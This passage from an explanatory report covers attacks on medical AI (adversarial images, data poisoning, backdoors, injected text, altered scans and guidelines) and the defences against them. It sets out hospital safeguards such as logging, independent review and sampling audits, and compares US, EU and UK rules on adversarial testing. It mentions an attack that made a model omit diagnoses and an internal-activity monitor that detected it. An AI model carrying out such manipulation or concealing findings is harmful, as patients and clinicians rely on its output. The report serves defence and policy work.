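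The method treats the findings as true, so it can't correct a false laboratory result or an altered scan. Exam cases are also much shorter and tidier than real records, where the relevant findings may be spread over years of notes.

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used software to translate a model's internal activity into readable text, which a second model then judged. For one type of attack that made the model leave out diagnoses, this method flagged 49 of 50 cases, compared with 2 of 50 from the answer alone. In another condition, it flagged only 7 of 50. The researchers have not yet tested the method against attacks designed to evade it. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give to hospitals.

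### What hospitals can do themselves

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain the model or make the manufacturer sign scans, but it can control who can change the data. Diagnostic software needs to read scans and store its own results, but it rarely needs permission to overwrite the originals. Most staff who use a guideline library don't need to edit it either, and the hospital can require a second person to approve each change. These limits would stop an outsider who steals an ordinary account, though not an insider with legitimate editing rights.

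Suppliers need the same scrutiny. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk*, Hardner (2026) describes a warning from two US radiology organisations that outside cloud and AI services can become a single point of failure if nobody actively manages them. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* separates the available protections that hospitals can put in place from those that vendors have to build, and reports that many of both are not in common use.

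Logging can help staff find an attack and undo it, though it doesn't block one. A useful log records who changed a file or guideline and when. For AI, it should also keep the exact input, the model version, the standing instructions and any documents the system looked up. Investigators can then run the case again and see whether the answer changes when they restore the original data. The log should go to a separate server, so that someone who breaks into the image archive can't easily erase the evidence. The log would also help with the 105 alerts in the earlier example, because software could first pick out the scans that somebody had edited.

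A second reading can catch attacks that software misses, as long as it is independent of the first. A second doctor should not see the AI's answer before giving their own, and a second AI should not share the first one's pre-trained network. If the image itself may be false, the second reader needs to compare it with the scanner's copy, an earlier scan or a new test.

Hospitals can't practically repeat every reading, but rechecking a random sample can expose a long-running attack. If a hospital rechecks 5% of the scans that the AI marked as normal, it has only a 5% chance of selecting any particular altered scan. If the attacker alters 50 such scans, the chance of selecting at least one is about 92% ($1 - 0.95^{50}$), though the reader still has to notice the error. Sampling therefore works better against fraud or a poisoned model than against an attack on one patient.

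Finally, staff need a way to switch the tool off, and a named person on each shift with the authority to do it. However, in the busy radiology department described earlier, turning off prioritisation would increase the average wait from 6 minutes to 95 for scans that the AI would have flagged. The department would need another way to find urgent cases, such as asking the referring doctors to phone. A patient whose insulin app may have been compromised would need finger-prick tests and a plan for manual doses.

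AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that the same two organisations want radiology departments to train staff and prepare for recovery after data breaches and ransomware. As part of this preparation, departments could practise working without the AI. Before switching it back on, they would have to find out what the attacker changed and restore a clean version. For a poisoned model, that means a version from before the poisoning, if one exists.

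## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

A hospital can't make a manufacturer test its model against attacks, but a regulator could keep the product off the market until the manufacturer does. As of December 2026, no binding rule in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically requires manufacturers to show that a diagnostic AI withstands adversarial examples, poisoned data or injected text. All three impose broader safety or security duties that cover part of the problem.

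| Place | Binding on device makers now | Text that names attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Security plan, secure design and list of software components, for devices that can connect to the internet | Draft guidance from January 2025 |
| European Union | Safety and information security under medical device law | Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
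| United Kingdom | General safety duties under medical device law | Voluntary government code |

### Security duties in the United States

The binding US duties come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied to new device applications since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts even a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, so most diagnostic AI sold as a device is probably covered.

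The maker of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, including flaws that outside researchers report. It must also supply patches, list the device's software components, and have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device if the evidence is inadequate (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025).

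The FDA's guidance on meeting these duties, issued on 3 February 2026, replaced a version from June 2025. It is advisory, so a maker may satisfy the law in another way. It applies the same security objectives to devices containing AI as to other devices, including protecting data from unauthorised changes. It also recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails.

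Penetration testing could reveal a way to replace a patient's scan before the AI analyzes it. Fuzz testing is less likely to reveal a weakness to adversarial examples, because an altered X-ray is still a valid file and random changes rarely have the same effect as calculated ones. Similarly, the list of components can include a piece of software without revealing a backdoor in the model.

Under the guidance, makers should also describe how a device would respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. The example given is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, but a model that many hospitals share raises the same question.

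According to Morgan Lewis, the 2025 version of the guidance did not explain how older devices that can no longer be patched could comply.

### The draft that names the attacks

The FDA addressed attacks on AI more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists seven risks that the draft asks makers of cyber devices to address in their applications. These risks include data poisoning and "model evasion", which covers inputs crafted to deceive a model. Others, such as bias and a gradual decline in performance, can also arise without an attacker.

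The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026 and made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA could miss that target, since at least one other document on the new list was carried over from the year before.

Even the final version will be non-binding. It could still change what companies do, because the FDA decides whether their evidence meets the binding duty, and a company that ignored a risk named in it would probably have to explain why.

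### Which software falls outside the rules?

These duties apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes clinical decision support software that meets four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), finalised in January, is FDA's current guidance on these conditions.

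An AI that reads X-rays or heart tracings fails the first condition, so it remains a device even if a doctor checks every result. An insulin app that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exclusion either. A language-model assistant that answers a doctor's questions about treatment might qualify, depending on what it does and whether the doctor can check its reasoning.

The last condition relies on human review, which did little to stop deliberate manipulation in Barrit and colleagues' experiment. Software can therefore be exempt from the device security duties because a doctor is expected to catch its errors, even when the doctor is unlikely to notice an attack.

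The FDA's 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics thought went beyond the law and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's commissioner at the time presented the new version as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the new guidance does not specifically mention AI. They also note that the agency issued it without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

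### Where do general chatbots stand?

A product's intended use largely determines whether it is a medical device. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing patients is making a medical claim, whereas one that sells a general assistant can say that health is one of many subjects people ask about. A patient may receive the same advice from either product. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) in a regulated way, although consumer tools are spreading.

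In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on a discussion paper about regulating medical devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft guidance nor a proposed change in policy. The paper's approach would rate a product's risk by how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a patient-facing tool any less directive.

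The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterward. This matters for manipulation because monitoring may reveal a fault that affects many patients but would probably miss a single altered scan.

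If a product is built on another company's language model, the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA information about the model for device makers to cite. The agency also asks how makers can detect and respond to updates to the model. An update could change how well a product resists injected text, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

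### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act is the most specific of these laws. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which seems broad enough to include injected text.

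The article's phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about which measures a product needs, and the article sets no minimum score under attack. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". The dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' fraud scenario is an authorised user who alters their own photographs, so it is unclear whether that duty would cover such a case.

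A medical AI is generally high-risk under the EU AI Act if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as EU device law does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The same body would check whether the AI meets the Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so makers would not need a separate approval.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems separately as high-risk, and the duties now apply to uses on that list from 2 December 2027. Some triage tools may therefore have to comply eight months earlier than other medical AI. A product on sale before the duties apply to it is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, so older models could remain in hospitals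 without having to meet Article 15.

In December 2025, the European Commission made a proposal, separate from the postponement, to move medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 does not apply directly. Under the proposal, the Commission could later add AI requirements to device law.

Until Article 15 applies, makers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the protections the software needs against unauthorised access. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial attacks, but an assessor could reasonably ask about them under those provisions.

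Since August 2025, the AI Act has required adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind many chatbots. This requirement concerns large-scale risks to society, so a developer could meet it without testing whether an altered message makes its chatbot recommend the wrong drug to an individual patient.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations require devices to be safe and perform as intended, but contain no specific test for adversarial attacks. Some decision support software falls into the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

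The MHRA has been working on rules better suited to AI. Its AI Airlock programme lets companies and regulators examine the problems that particular products raise, and in September 2025 the agency launched a national commission to advise on a new framework. Neither by itself places a duty on manufacturers. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, but it is voluntary.

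The NHS has its own requirements for health software. The clinical safety standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards and explain how it has controlled them, and DCB0160 requires the organisation using the software to do the same for its own setting. NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which include security. A manufacturer could list manipulated inputs as a hazard under these standards, and a hospital could ask how the software performed under attack before buying it, but neither step requires a set adversarial test.

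### What professional bodies ask of hospitals

Professional guidelines mostly concern how hospitals protect their systems. In 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published imaging cybersecurity guidelines for radiology staff and the people who run imaging systems. Four of the authors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. Healthcare in Europe reports that the authors recommend combining physical, technical and administrative safeguards, because a weakness in one can undermine the others.

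Reza Forghani, a co-author, warned that hospitals should never load outside discs or USB drives into their systems without careful checks. A virus scan would not detect altered pixels, so a hospital would also need to verify the image with the clinic that made it. The guidelines are voluntary and don't require manufacturers to prove anything about their models.

ECRI, the patient safety organisation that surveyed hospitals about AI errors, has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices once hospitals are using them. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November 2026. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The project creates no new duty for manufacturers or hospitals.

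Schabacker also questioned whether requiring a clinician to look at an AI-read X-ray gives much protection. A hospital that records only that someone looked doesn't know how often reviewers catch serious errors. It could find out by auditing its reviewers, for example by giving them cases with known AI errors. The audit could also include altered inputs, although ECRI has not said that the FDA project will.

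### Should adversarial testing be mandatory?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that current rules and validation practices do not adequately address attacks on medical AI, and that regulators rarely require adversarial testing. Manufacturers are better placed to run these tests than hospitals, which usually lack the necessary access to a finished product. Without a requirement, a company that pays for testing and publishes a poor result may lose sales to a competitor that never tested.

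The cost of testing depends on the tool. Running a 20-step attack on 1,000 X-rays takes about 20,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier, which is a small job for a modern graphics processor. Testing a language model's advice is more expensive because someone has to judge whether each answer is dangerous. The AI judges in the MPIB study disagreed so much about severe harm that a regulator would probably want clinicians to do at least some of the grading. Repairing a model that fails and retesting it could cost far more than the first test.

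Regulators would also have to agree on the test. Balli and colleagues' hardened model withstood small changes much better than larger ones, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the maximum change a regulator chose to test. A fixed test would also encourage companies to train their models against that particular attack. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a 2025 document, AAMI CR515, that gives detailed advice on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning. Threat modelling identifies who might attack a product and how, which helps in choosing tests, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

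A pass mark could make care worse. If a company could pass only by accepting the kind of accuracy loss that Mouton and colleagues measured, every patient would get a less accurate tool to protect against an attack that few, if any, would ever face.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports a risk-based approach but warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Its comments cover the FDA's general framework, not adversarial testing alone. The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

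Delaying a tool for a required security test can harm more patients than the test protects. Suppose a new tool would spare 10 patients a month from serious harm, and the test delays it by three months. The test would have to prevent serious harm to more than 30 patients over the product's life to do more good than harm. That is unlikely if attackers target one scan at a time and rarely succeed. A poisoned model or an altered guideline used by many hospitals could harm that many people, but a hidden backdoor is much harder to test for than a change to pixels. A company can avoid some of the delay by testing during development.

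The objections apply more strongly to a universal pass mark than to a duty to test and disclose. A regulator could require makers to run a few specified attacks suited to the product, report the results alongside the ordinary accuracy figures, and repeat the tests after major updates. Hospitals could then compare products without every maker being forced to sacrifice accuracy. A pass mark would be easier to justify for a tool that acts before anyone can check it, such as an automatic insulin pump. For the pump, the regulator could also require the maker to show that limits outside the model prevent a dangerous dose.
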